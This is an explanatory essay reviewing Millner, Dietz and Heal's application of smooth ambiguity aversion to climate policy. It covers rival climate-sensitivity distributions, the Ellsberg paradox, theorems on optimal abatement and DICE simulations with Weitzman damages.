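# Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy: Millner, Dietz and Heal on Rival Estimates of Climate Sensitivity

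## Rival estimates of climate sensitivity and the smooth ambiguity model

Climate sensitivity is the long-run rise in average global surface temperature that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere. Economists need it to weigh the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions (abatement) against the damage from warming. Nobody knows its exact value, so they use a probability distribution. Under expected utility theory, the standard method, the economist chooses one distribution, works out how well off people would be at each possible sensitivity, and takes the probability-weighted average. But climate scientists have published many conflicting distributions.

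Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, asked how to judge policy when there are rival estimates of climate sensitivity. The US National Bureau of Economic Research published their working paper in June 2010. The final version, *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2012), went online in October 2012 and into print in 2013. In it, they separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where it is unclear which probability distribution is right. They borrowed a decision rule that treats the two differently, proved a theorem about the best level of abatement under that rule, and used the rule in a climate-economy model to value two fixed policies.

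### Twenty distributions

Millner, Dietz and Heal used 20 distributions for climate sensitivity that Malte Meinshausen and colleagues collated in 2009. Heal and Millner (2013) list them by name in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*. The distributions date from 2001 to 2007 and come from 16 studies, four of which supply two each, based on different starting assumptions (priors). Nearly all of them give a sensitivity below 1°C a very low probability, and most put most of their weight between 2 and 4.5°C. They differ largely in the upper tail, where the worst damage would be.

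To produce such a curve, scientists usually run a climate model in many configurations, because its parameter values are uncertain, and then weight the sensitivity from each run by how plausible that run's parameters are. Some teams treated all runs as equally likely. Others asked experts for their priors, and most later teams scored each run by how well it matched past climate. Studies also used different evidence about past climate. Some used the distant past, some the cooling after large volcanic eruptions, and some only the twentieth-century thermometer record. Heal and Millner argue that pooling all the data wouldn't remove the disagreement, because modelling groups represent the physics differently and no single model is generally accepted.

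Millner and colleagues argue that nobody has an objective way to pick the best estimate of climate sensitivity. Scientists already used the historical record to produce the estimates, so they can't use the same record to rank them. A clean test would require raising CO2 on a second Earth and observing the result.

Averaging the curves looks more promising, but it is harder to justify here than in fields such as election forecasting. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, give the example of Nate Silver's election forecasts, which combined many polls and beat any single one. Silver had roughly independent polls and a track record for each. The sensitivity estimates share data and modelling assumptions to a degree that nobody can measure, so any weights on them are largely a matter of judgement. Millner and colleagues give each curve a weight of one twentieth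 because they have no reason to prefer one over another. As a result, the four studies with two curves count double. Millner and colleagues refuse to give the resulting average the same standing as a distribution that comes from comparing a model with data.

Millner, Dietz and Heal also admit that the economic damage from a given warming and the future cost of abatement are probably more ambiguous than climate sensitivity. They chose climate sensitivity because there were no credible distributions for the other two.

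### Where the estimates stand now

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had met the same difficulty. Chambers and Melkonyan (2017) point out in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change* that the IPCC's 2007 report contained 18 sensitivity distributions, and that the IPCC remarked there that no established formal method existed for estimating a single one. In 2013 the IPCC still gave a "likely" range (at least a 66% chance) of 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had arrived at in 1979.

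In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined all the main kinds of evidence on climate sensitivity in one Bayesian calculation and got a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), from the IPCC's 2021 report, put the best estimate at 3°C, the very likely range (90%) at 2 to 5°C and the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as before. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) attributes the change in the 2020 assessment partly to new evidence and partly to the new method. The range still depended on judgement, since switching between two priors that each had advocates moved an end of it as much as leaving out a whole line of evidence.

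Researchers disagree about whether the range has narrowed since 2021. One 2024 estimate puts sensitivity at 3.3°C, with a 95% interval of only 3.18 to 3.44°C. Sherwood and Forest are sceptical of such precision in general. They think the recent studies that claimed a narrower range each chose one plausible set of assumptions and ignored the others, which makes a distribution too narrow. They recommend averaging over the plausible alternatives. Forest's own work supplied four of the 20 curves.

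Work from 2025 and 2026 supports both low and high estimates of climate sensitivity. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes the true value as still under active debate and cites recent results from about 2.2°C (with a 90% range of 1.6 to 3.0°C) to 4.5°C. The Norwegian climate research centre CICERO reports in *Observed trend in earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* that satellite measurements of the heat entering and leaving the planet favour the upper half of the IPCC's range. In a comparison with 37 climate models, the models with low sensitivity reproduced the satellite data less well.

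Estimates of the transient response show a similar split. This is the warming at the moment CO2 doubles if it rises by 1% a year, and it is smaller than climate sensitivity and easier to infer from temperatures so far. Boardman and colleagues estimate it at 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, get 1.9 to 2.6°C, which puts Boardman's central estimate below their range. Gyuleva's team argues that natural variability held down the recent warming trend and so made earlier estimates too low. Both teams used the same generation of climate models and temperatures up to 2024.

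Statisticians have meanwhile continued to combine models. In *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) weighted 37 climate models by how well they matched observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024. Those years come after the models' historical simulations end, which partly answers the objection about using the record twice. But nine years is a short test, and they estimate warming per ton of CO2 emitted, not climate sensitivity. More data should help in time. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds in simulations that future temperature readings narrow the 5–95% range for climate sensitivity by 42%.

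The ambiguity remains, though the 20 curves probably overstate it by today's standards, especially at the extremes. Any figure economists calculate from the curves reflects the science of the 2000s.

### Ellsberg's choices and the sure-thing principle

The case for using a single distribution despite rival estimates goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he proposed a set of axioms, or conditions on a person's choices, and proved that anyone whose choices satisfy them all acts as if maximising expected utility under one set of probabilities. These probabilities follow from the person's choices, so nobody has to supply them beforehand.

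One of the axioms is the sure-thing principle. If two options lead to the same result in some circumstance, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. For example, a bettor might choose between two tickets on a horse. If the horse wins, the prize is a trip to Paris with one ticket and to London with the other. If it loses, the prize is a trip to Rome with either ticket. A bettor who picks the Paris ticket should still pick it if the losing prize on both tickets changes from Rome to Los Angeles. Heal and Millner, who take the example from Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, concede that the principle is hard to argue with on its own.

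In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many people violate the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered the same prize for betting on red or on black, most people bet on red. If yellow also wins under both bets, the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and most people choose "black or yellow". Yellow pays the same under both bets in each choice, so by the sure-thing principle it should not affect which bet people prefer. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. The natural interpretation is that people prefer known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow".

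### The smooth ambiguity rule

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a decision rule in 2005 that allows for this preference. For a choice of abatement it reads:

V(a) = Σ p_m φ(EU_m(a))

Here a is the level of abatement and V(a) is its score, where higher is better. The letter m labels the candidate models, which are the distributions for climate sensitivity, and the sum runs over all of them. EU_m(a) is the expected utility of abatement level a if model m is right, which is the average of the utilities at each possible sensitivity, weighted by model m's probabilities. The second-order weight p_m is the subjective probability that model m is right, and the weights add up to one. The function φ (phi) converts each model's expected utility into a score before the second averaging, and its shape represents the attitude to ambiguity.

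If φ is a straight line, the two averages collapse into one, and the rule is ordinary expected utility under the weighted average of the distributions. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises ever less steeply, a drop in expected utility under one model costs more than an equal rise under another model brings in. By Jensen's inequality,

Σ p_m φ(EU_m(a)) ≤ φ(Σ p_m EU_m(a))

The right-hand side is the score the policy would have if its expected utility under every model equaled the average. The more its expected utility varies across models, the further its actual score falls below that. A concave utility function produces risk aversion in the same way, but there the variation is across outcomes instead of models.

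Millner and colleagues use a standard utility function of consumption c, U(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), in which η (eta) sets both risk aversion and the wish to smooth consumption over time. With η = 2 this becomes U = −1/c. Utility is then negative, and the matching form of φ is

φ(U) = −(−U)^(1+ξ)/(1+ξ)

where ξ (xi) is the coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion. At ξ = 0 the function is a straight line. Their representative ambiguity-averse planner has ξ = 10, the top of a range of 5 to 10 that Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger derived from laboratory experiments.

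The following example applies the rule to invented numbers. It uses two models, each with a weight of one half. In model 1 the climate hardly reacts to emissions, so abatement is a small net cost. In model 2 it reacts strongly. The last two columns give the constant level of consumption that would be exactly as good as the policy.

| Policy | Expected utility, model 1 | Expected utility, model 2 | Equivalent consumption, ξ = 0 | Equivalent consumption, ξ = 10 |
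|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| Abatement | −1.05 | −1.15 | 0.909 | 0.900 |

When ξ = 0, only the averages matter. They are −1.25 without abatement and −1.10 with it. Since U = −1/c, these correspond to consumption of 0.800 and 0.909, so abatement is worth a 13.6% increase in constant consumption.

At ξ = 10, the rule raises the size of each expected utility to the eleventh power before averaging. Without abatement, the two powers are 1 and about 86.5, and their average is about 43.7. The eleventh root of that is 1.410, so the planner treats doing nothing as equivalent to a sure utility of −1.410, close to the bad model's −1.5. With abatement, the powers are about 1.71 and 4.65, and the same steps give −1.111. Abatement is now worth about 26.9%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lower value of doing nothing. Aversion to ambiguity reduces that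 value by 11%, because the models disagree widely about it, and reduces the value of abatement by only 1%. As ξ rises without limit, the planner comes to consider only the worst model for each policy, and the 26.9% rises towards 30.4%.

Whether a policy gains or loses value as ξ rises depends on the numbers. Abatement gains value here because it brings the two models' results closer together, whereas a policy that drove them further apart would lose value.

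### Is it rational to dislike ambiguity?

A strict Bayesian holds that Savage's axioms define rational choice. On this view, Ellsberg's findings about how people behave don't show how they ought to behave, and a government with poor information about the climate must still make the hard probability judgements and act on them.

Millner and colleagues reply that people tend to stand by their choices in Ellsberg's experiment even after someone explains how those choices violate expected utility theory, as Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974. In the Allais paradox, where people also violate the theory, they often change their choices. This contrast is only suggestive, since people can also stand by mistakes. Heal and Millner don't base their case on Ellsberg's experiment, and they accept that following the sure-thing principle in it is not irrational.

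Millner, Dietz and Heal put more weight on an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler. A Bayesian who is asked whether the US president six years from now will be a Democrat has to answer with a probability, say 62.4%. To many people, giving any such number would be "akin to pretending that we know something that we don't". Gilboa and colleagues distinguish internal coherence, the appeal of each axiom taken separately, from external coherence, which is whether the axioms' implications make sense in a real problem. Savage's axioms do well on internal coherence but badly on external coherence wherever information is poor, because they don't allow the answer "I'm not so sure".

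That argument also poses a problem for the smooth ambiguity rule, which needs an exact weight p_m for every model. A weight of one twentieth is no better founded than a 62.4% chance of a Democrat. Its defenders can say that the rule at least keeps made-up numbers separate from those derived from data. An older rule by Gilboa and Schmeidler ranks each policy by its worst expected utility over a set of distributions. It needs no weights, but it can't account for some distributions being more believable than others.

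Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein added objections about choice over time in 2009. Ellsberg's urn can illustrate the kind of problem they had in mind. Suppose someone has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and then learns that the ball is not yellow. The choice is now between red and black, and this person prefers red. The person must then either abandon the earlier plan, though nothing unexpected has happened, or let the choice depend on a prize for yellow that can no longer be won. Heal and Millner treat this as a technical matter. In 2009, Klibanoff and colleagues published a version of the smooth rule for decisions over time. It keeps plans consistent without the special restriction on the set of distributions that the worst-case rule requires, but it can make the value of a bet depend on the stages in which information arrives.

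Giving up Savage's axioms leaves open which rule should replace them. One can drop the sure-thing principle or the axiom that a decision maker must be able to rank every pair of options. In the second case, a new policy beats the status quo only if it does better under every distribution in the set. Chambers and Melkonyan compared this unanimity rule with the worst-case rule in a simple numerical model, holding the science, discounting and attitude to risk fixed. The planner using the worst-case rule acted on climate change immediately, while the planner using the unanimity rule stayed with business as usual.

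Heal and Millner call the Bayesian position defensible, since someone may find it hard to name probabilities and still accept that difficulty for the sake of consistency. Heal and Millner would keep expected utility for private decisions and for public ones with small stakes. Where many plausible models conflict, nobody can test them properly and the future of humanity is at stake, they find it "at best bold, and at worst dishonest" to act as if the probabilities were known. But a Bayesian can also be honest about the evidence, by publishing all 20 curves next to the weights. The main disagreement is over whether a government should pay extra for a policy because the models agree about how it will turn out. A Bayesian would pay only for what the policy adds to expected utility.

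## What theory shows about ambiguity aversion and abatement

Millner, Dietz and Heal first asked how the best level of abatement changes when a planner becomes more averse to ambiguity. They left time out of this part, so the planner chooses a single level of abatement, a, to get the highest score V(a) under the smooth ambiguity rule.

### How the weights change

At the best level, a*, a little more abatement neither raises nor lowers the score, so the derivative of V is zero:

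Σ p_m φ′(EU_m(a*)) EU_m′(a*) = 0

Here EU_m′ is the slope of model m's expected utility, which is what a little more abatement would add if model m is right. Dividing through by the sum of all the terms p_n φ′(EU_n(a*)) turns the multipliers into weights that add up to one:

Σ p̂_m EU_m′(a*) = 0, where p̂_m = φ′(EU_m(a*)) p_m / Σ φ′(EU_n(a*)) p_n

An ambiguity-neutral planner faces the same condition with the original weights p_m. Ambiguity aversion therefore affects the choice only by replacing p_m with the adjusted weight p̂_m.

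A concave φ is steepest where expected utility is low, so it raises the weight on the worse models. In the earlier numerical example with ξ = 10, the adjusted weight on the worse model is about 98% without abatement but only 71% with it. The adjusted weights therefore depend on the policy as well as on the planner's attitude to ambiguity, which complicates the problem.

Proposition 1 generalises this shift towards the bad models. Millner and colleagues took it from an earlier version of Gierlinger and Gollier (2010), *Socially efficient discounting under ambiguity aversion*. Suppose a second planner is more ambiguity-averse than the first, so that φ_2 = f(φ_1) for some increasing and concave f. At any given level of abatement, the ratio of the second planner's adjusted weight on model m to the first's is proportional to f′(φ_1(EU_m)). Since f′ falls as its argument rises, this ratio is highest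 for the worst model and falls as the models improve.

More ambiguity aversion makes the planner act more pessimistically, but the effect on abatement depends on what the planner is pessimistic about. A planner who fears that the climate is very sensitive will want more abatement, while one who fears that abatement is very expensive will want less. Similarly, Gierlinger and Gollier found that pessimism does not always lower the social discount rate.

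### When more aversion means more abatement

Proposition 2 supplies a condition that settles the direction. It assumes that every model's expected utility is strictly concave in abatement (EU_m″ < 0), so that each extra unit helps less than the one before. It then covers two cases:

- If, at every level of abatement, the models with lower expected utility are those where extra abatement helps more, an increase in ambiguity aversion raises a*.
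- If, at every level of abatement, the models with lower expected utility are those where extra abatement helps less, an increase in ambiguity aversion lowers a*.

Abatement rises if (EU_m − EU_n)(EU_m′ − EU_n′) ≤ 0 for every pair of models and every abatement level a, and it falls if the product is always at least zero. Millner and colleagues call these patterns anti-comonotonic and comonotonic, respectively. In both cases the planner moves towards a level of abatement at which the models disagree less about expected utility.

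The proof starts at the old optimum, where the terms p_m φ′(EU_m) EU_m′ add up to zero, so some models must have positive slopes and others negative ones. Under the anti-comonotonic pattern, the positive slopes belong to the worse models. Greater aversion multiplies each term by f′(φ(EU_m)), which is larger for worse models. It therefore multiplies the positive terms by larger factors than the negative ones, and the sum can't fall below zero. Since V is concave, the new optimum can't lie below the old one. The comonotonic case works the same way with the signs reversed.

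These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They imply that the models' utility curves never cross, which Millner and colleagues concede is a strong restriction. The proof requires only that, at the old optimum, every model in which more abatement would raise utility has lower utility than every model in which less abatement would raise it.

In 2008, Andreas Lange and Nicolas Treich studied ambiguity aversion in a two-period model of climate policy. They concluded that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for raising or lowering emissions today, because the effect depends on the particular costs and benefits over time. Their results on ambiguity aversion also relied on specific functional forms. Proposition 2 does not require them, but it gives an answer only where the ranking of the models lines up with the ranking of their slopes.

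In *Playing It Safe*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2023) studied the choice between two given policies. They asked when a planner who prefers one policy will still prefer it after any increase in ambiguity aversion, whatever the weights on the models. This holds if and only if, for any model that favours the policy and any model that favours its rival, the policy's two expected utilities lie between the rival's two. The earlier numerical example meets this condition, since −1.05 and −1.15 both lie between −1.0 and −1.5.

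### Unknown damages and unknown costs

The following illustrations use invented numbers. Each has two equally weighted models and φ(x) = −exp(−2x), and abatement runs from 0 to 1.

In the first, the damages are unknown. Model 1 has no climate damage, and model 2 has damage of 1 − a. Abatement costs a²/2 in both:

EU_1 = −a²/2 and EU_2 = −(1 − a) − a²/2

The slope of expected utility with respect to abatement a is −a under model 1 and 1 − a under model 2. An ambiguity-neutral planner weights the models equally and chooses a = 0.50, where the average slope is zero. At that point an ambiguity-averse planner gives model 2 an adjusted weight of 0.73, so the weighted slope is positive and more abatement is worthwhile. As abatement rises, the gap in expected utility between the models shrinks and the weight on model 2 falls. The weighted slope reaches zero at a ≈ 0.66, where the gap is 0.34 instead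 of 0.50. Average expected utility is slightly lower there, at −0.388 instead of −0.375.

In the second illustration the costs are unknown. Abatement brings a benefit of a in both models, but costs three times as much in model 2:

EU_1 = a − a²/2 and EU_2 = a − 3a²/2

The neutral planner again chooses 0.50. At that point, extra abatement now does harm in the worse model, where the slope is −0.5, compared with +0.5 in model 1. The averse planner gives the worse model an adjusted weight of 0.62 and so cuts abatement to about 0.45, which narrows the gap between the models from 0.25 to about 0.21. The planner facing unknown damages was equally cautious but abated more than the neutral planner.

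Both kinds of ambiguity can also occur together. Suppose that damage without abatement is either 0 or 1 and that abatement costs either a²/4 or 3a²/4, which gives four equally weighted models. From worst to best, their slopes at a = 0.50 are 0.25, 0.75, −0.75 and −0.25. The slopes neither rise nor fall steadily, so Proposition 2 doesn't apply. But more abatement would help in the two worst models and hurt in the two best, so the proof still works. The optimum rises from 0.50 to about 0.62.

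An early draft by Millner and colleagues contained another example outside the conditions, which the published paper omits. In this example, damage follows a normal distribution with an uncertain mean, and each unit of abatement removes a fixed share of the damage at a fixed cost. Millner and colleagues concluded that ambiguity aversion raises abatement when its expected benefit exceeds its cost and lowers it otherwise, but their formula has a sign error. Solving the example again shows that aversion moves the planner towards removing all the damage. If abatement costs more than it saves on average, a planner without ambiguity aversion would stop short of that point, so aversion raises abatement, much as a cautious person buys more of an overpriced insurance policy.

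### Which case fits climate policy?

The published paper has an example of its own, close to the unknown-damages illustration. In one model the climate doesn't respond to emissions. In the other it does, and abatement raises the probability π(a) that damages will be low (d_L) instead of high (d_H). With u_0 for the utility of today's climate and Λ(a) for the cost of abatement,

EU_1 = u_0 − Λ(a) and EU_2 = u_0 − Λ(a) + π(a)(d_H − d_L) − d_H

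Under Proposition 3, more ambiguity aversion raises optimal abatement in this example if π rises at a decreasing rate and Λ at an increasing rate. But the cost Λ(a) is the same in both models, so the example excludes ambiguity about costs, which would work against abatement. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Millner, Dietz and Heal acknowledged that they had assumed away uncertainty about costs. They called this "a reasonable shortcut" because the uncertainty about benefits is thought to be much larger.

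Millner and colleagues argue that ambiguity probably falls as abatement rises, at least over a reasonable range of policies, and that ambiguity aversion therefore favours more abatement. Abating little exposes a planner to ambiguity about the science and the damages, while abating a lot exposes the planner to ambiguity about costs. At the very high end of the estimates they cite, keeping CO2 at 450 parts per million would cost about 10% of world GDP in present value. They expect that a climate sensitivity above about 6°C would bring a lasting global catastrophe, and that this cost would hardly matter by comparison.

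This is a judgement about magnitudes, not part of the theorem. It is plausible for a world that abates very little, since a high sensitivity then means both a worse outcome and more damage for abatement to prevent. Even there, it could fail if the worst models implied damage that no feasible abatement could prevent. Extra effort would then help least where expected utility is lowest, and aversion would lower abatement. The evidence is also uneven, since Millner and colleagues compared one measured ambiguity with two unmeasured ones. In the IPCC's 2021 assessment, a sensitivity above 6°C looks less likely than it did in several of the 20 curves.

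A further weakness is that the argument compares total losses, while the best policy depends on the effect of the next unit of abatement. Suppose that in the four-model illustration costs stay the same, but damage without abatement is 0.375 or 0.625 instead of 0 or 1. At a = 0.50, damages and costs now each move expected utility by 0.125, so neither ambiguity is larger than the other. Yet the averse planner lowers abatement slightly, to about 0.49, because one more unit widens the disagreement about costs twice as fast as it narrows the disagreement about damages. For ambiguity aversion to favour abatement, the ambiguity about damages has to be large enough to make up for this, and we can't tell from the theorem whether it is.

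Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang have since used smooth ambiguity preferences in a climate-economy model to compute the effect of aversion to each kind of ambiguity separately. The journal's publisher, KeAi, summarizes their results in *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025). Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions by 51.49% from business as usual. The cut rises to 56.93% with aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity and to 54.11% with aversion to ambiguity about damages, but falls to 48.79% with aversion to ambiguity about abatement costs.

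The effects go in the directions Millner and colleagues expected, and ambiguity about sensitivity has the largest effect. But they also predicted that ambiguity about damages would matter much more than ambiguity about costs, and in Liu's results the two effects are almost the same size, at 2.6 and 2.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the numbers depend on how much ambiguity Liu's team assumed for each factor. Climate damage is also only 1.46% of output in the Liu team's baseline, far from the catastrophe that the original argument relies on.

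Other economists have found effects that depend on where the uncertainty lies. Carli (2025), in *Green Ambiguity*, modelled an economy in which ambiguity-averse people are unsure how productive the green sector will be. When they lose confidence in it, investment can shift to the polluting sector and emissions can rise in the short term. Rebonato, Ronzani and Melin (2023) considered a policymaker who doesn't know the true parameters of the climate-economy model DICE and who, for political reasons, can't act optimally. The policymaker's best remaining option depended strongly on which part of the model was most uncertain.

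Societies pay for abatement now and avoid most of the damage decades later, so the discount rate affects how much the disagreement about damages matters today. A single-period model can't capture this, and Heal and Millner themselves call it "seriously deficient" as a guide to what ambiguity aversion does in detailed dynamic models.

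## What the DICE simulation of two fixed policies shows

To account for time, Millner and colleagues used DICE, William Nordhaus's model linking economic growth, emissions, warming and economic damage. They valued two fixed schedules of emissions cuts to measure how much more a given abatement policy is worth to a planner who dislikes ambiguity. Because they did not look for the best schedule, the simulation does not test the theorem about optimal abatement.

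### From climate sensitivity to consumption

In DICE, capital and labour produce output, output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming lowers output after a lag. Millner and colleagues set savings at 22% of output, the model's default, and fixed each period's emissions cuts in advance. Only climate sensitivity, S, varied. Each value of S produces one path of consumption per person, c_t(S), over about 200 years.

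Both schedules come from Nordhaus's 2008 book. One is business as usual, and the other aims to hold CO2 to 560 parts per million, twice the pre-industrial level. Nordhaus calculated the cuts for the 560 target using an idealised run of DICE that assumed no damage below the target and very high damage above it. The policy fixes these cuts rather than capping CO2, so it can miss the target under a different S or damage function.

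Each of the 20 equally weighted distributions gives its own expected utility of consumption in each period, EU_m(c_t).

### Two assumptions about learning

Scientists will know more about climate sensitivity in 50 years, and a full model would include this learning. The planner would update every distribution, and the weights on them, after each new observation. Millner and colleagues count at least 59 extra variables for the model to track, two for each distribution and 19 for the weights. The most advanced models with learning at the time had three to five such variables in total.

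They computed two extreme cases instead. In one, the planner finds out which distribution is right after a single 30-year step, though S itself remains uncertain:

V = U(c_0) + β φ⁻¹[ Σ p_m φ( Σ β^(t−1) EU_m(c_t) ) ]

The inner sum is model m's expected utility over all later periods, discounted by the factor β. The function φ applies once, to these totals, and its inverse φ⁻¹ turns the result back into units of utility.

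In the other case nobody ever learns anything. The calculation starts in the last period and works backwards:

W_t = φ⁻¹[ Σ p_m φ( EU_m(c_t) + β W_(t+1) ) ], and V = U(c_0) + β W_1

Here W_t is the value of everything from period t onwards, and it is zero after the last period.

In their 2010 working paper, Millner and colleagues wrote that the learning and no-learning cases bound the welfare effects. These cases are extremes of learning, but neither formula always gives the lower value. In the no-learning formula, every model shares the same W_(t+1), so the models disagree about only one period at a time. Take two equally weighted models, two future periods, ξ = 10 and no discounting. If one model gives an expected utility of −1 in both periods and the other gives −1.5, the future is worth −2.82 with learning and −2.76 without. If both give −1 in the first period and they disagree only in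 the second, the order reverses, with −2.36 with learning and −2.41 without. It seems safer to treat the two formulas as test cases than as upper and lower limits.

### The measure of welfare and the discount rate

The outcome, Δ, is the percentage by which abatement raises constant-equivalent consumption above business as usual, as in the earlier example with invented numbers:

Δ = (V_abate / V_BAU)^(1/(1−η)) − 1

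The main runs use η = 2, which both Nordhaus and the economist Martin Weitzman had recommended.

Millner and colleagues use two values for the utility discount rate δ, 0.1% and 1.5% a year, without favoring either. At 0.1%, utility a century from now counts about 90% as much as utility today, and at 1.5% about 23% as much. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (Cai, 2020) traces the higher rate to Nordhaus, who calibrated it to match the growth of consumption, and the lower one to Nicholas Stern, who chose it on ethical grounds.

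### How firm is ξ = 10?

The value of ξ is much less well supported. It is the highest value in Gollier and Gierlinger's range, which is based on experiments that Colin Camerer reviewed in 1999.

Suppose two equally weighted models each predict consumption with certainty, one at 100 and the other at 80. With η = 2, an ambiguity-neutral planner would value this prospect the same as a certain 88.9. For a planner with ambiguity aversion of ξ = 10, the equivalent is 84.6.

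There is decent evidence that people involved in climate policy dislike ambiguity. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested 80 participants at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris, 43 of them negotiators. Participants could win €50 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn either from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or from one with 100 balls in an unknown mix. Of these participants, 57.5% preferred the urn with the known mix, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the other urn. Among 189 university students, 70.4% chose the urn with the known mix.

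Another urn in the same experiment was closer to the climate problem. Participants knew only that one expert thought all the balls were red and another thought they were all black. About 51% of the policymakers preferred the 50–50 urn to this one. These bets show which urn people preferred, but not how strongly, and only one participant in 50 played for real money.

*Ellsberg re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016) estimated a coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion of about 0.5 from students' choices between bets with known odds and bets on which two experts disagreed. This isn't directly comparable with ξ = 10, because the students were also much less risk-averse than a planner with η = 2, but both sets of preferences can be applied to the same prospect. In one version of the estimates, a prospect of either 100 or 80 is worth 89.8 to the students if they know the odds are even, and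 89.6 if the two figures come from rival models. Ambiguity therefore lowers the value by 0.2 for the students, compared with 4.3 for the planner. The prizes were only a few tens of euros, and the calculation ignored the students' other wealth, which lowers the estimate of their risk aversion. So the experiment can't show that 10 is too high for climate policy, but it doesn't support a figure that large.

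The simulation also assumes that φ has constant relative ambiguity aversion. The students' choices fitted that assumption, and Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty*, again report constant relative and decreasing absolute aversion. Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, instead found that overall, aversion declined in both absolute and relative terms as people became better off, although constant absolute aversion described about 40% of them reasonably well. They changed the number of balls of known colours, or which colours won, so that the chance of winning rose by a known amount or a known factor, and checked whether the value people put on the bet changed to match.

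With η = 2, the φ in the simulation instead has increasing absolute ambiguity aversion, because −φ″/φ′ equals ξ/(−U), which rises as utility increases towards zero. It is unclear whether this matters for Δ. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, adds that people who react less to ambiguity as they become better off may have changed their minds about how plausible each model is, without any change in their attitude to ambiguity.

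### Two damage functions

Millner and colleagues ran everything with two damage functions. In standard DICE, warming of T degrees above the pre-industrial level multiplies output by

1 / (1 + 0.0028T²)

Weitzman thought the resulting losses implausibly low at high temperatures and added a steep term. With rounded coefficients, his version is

1 / (1 + (0.049T)² + (0.16T)^6.75)

Cai notes that this makes 6°C of warming cost half of output.

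| Warming | Output lost, standard DICE | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 4°C | 4.3% | 9% |
| 5°C | 6.5% | 25% |
| 6°C | 9.2% | 50% |

The curves diverge only at higher temperatures, where economists have almost no evidence. They usually estimate the loss at about 2.5°C and extend it upwards along an assumed curve. Warming of 5°C would exceed the warming since the peak of the last ice age, so scientists can do little more than speculate about its effects.

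### The results

With standard DICE damages, ambiguity aversion hardly matters. Δ rises slowly and almost in a straight line as ξ increases, at either discount rate.

With Weitzman's damages and δ = 0.1%, Δ rises from about 20% at ξ = 0 to about 45% at ξ = 10. The ambiguity premium, here the value that ambiguity aversion adds to abatement, is about 25 percentage points. Constant-equivalent consumption under business as usual is 83% of its level under abatement for an ambiguity-neutral planner and 69% for the ambiguity-averse one.

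The abatement schedule beats business as usual even without ambiguity aversion (ξ = 0), for both discount rates and both damage functions. Ambiguity aversion strengthens the case for it.

Millner and colleagues also varied η, which economists had studied far more than ξ. With standard damages, Δ falls steeply as η rises, and the curves for ξ = 0 and ξ = 10 nearly coincide. With Weitzman's damages, moving ξ from 0 to 10 changes Δ about as much as changing η does. This second result is their main evidence that economists had neglected an important parameter in ξ, and it depends on Weitzman's steep damage function.

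### Why the upper tails matter so much

If climate sensitivity is low, even business as usual brings little warming, so it hardly matters that the 20 distributions differ at low values. If it is high, business as usual leads to temperatures at which losses under Weitzman's damage function rise quickly. Modest differences in the probability of high sensitivity then produce large differences in future consumption. The utility function, U = −1/c, amplifies these differences because further losses reduce utility more when consumption is already low. φ then shifts weight towards the distributions with the worst results. With standard damages, losses stay small even in the tails, so φ has little effect.

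As ξ increases, Δ under Weitzman's damages levels off because each policy's value comes to depend only on its worst distribution. This effect can already be strong at ξ = 10. For example, if 19 of the 20 equally weighted distributions give an expected utility of −1 and the last gives −1.5, the last one's weight rises from 5% to an adjusted 75%. With an initial weight of 1%, its adjusted weight would be 37%. The choice of equal weights could therefore affect the result considerably, as could one or two unusually fat tails. The 20 curves probably exaggerate the extremes by today's standards, so a new run with current estimates would probably give a smaller premium.

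### Ambiguity and the discount rate

Millner and colleagues also interpret the results through the social discount rate ρ, the rate at which a planner marks down future consumption. Christian Traeger, and separately Gollier and Gierlinger, had derived a formula for it under the smooth ambiguity model:

ρ = δ + ημ − (η²/2)(σ² + σ0²) − ξ|1−η²|σ0²/2

Within each model, consumption growth has variance σ², and the models' mean growth rates vary around μ with variance σ0². The term ημ raises the discount rate because people in the future will be richer, and the next term lowers it because growth is risky. The last term, which is new, reflects ambiguity aversion and lowers the discount rate further, making the distant benefits of abatement worth more today. Ambiguity aversion has this effect with normally distributed growth and the power functions used here, but not in general.

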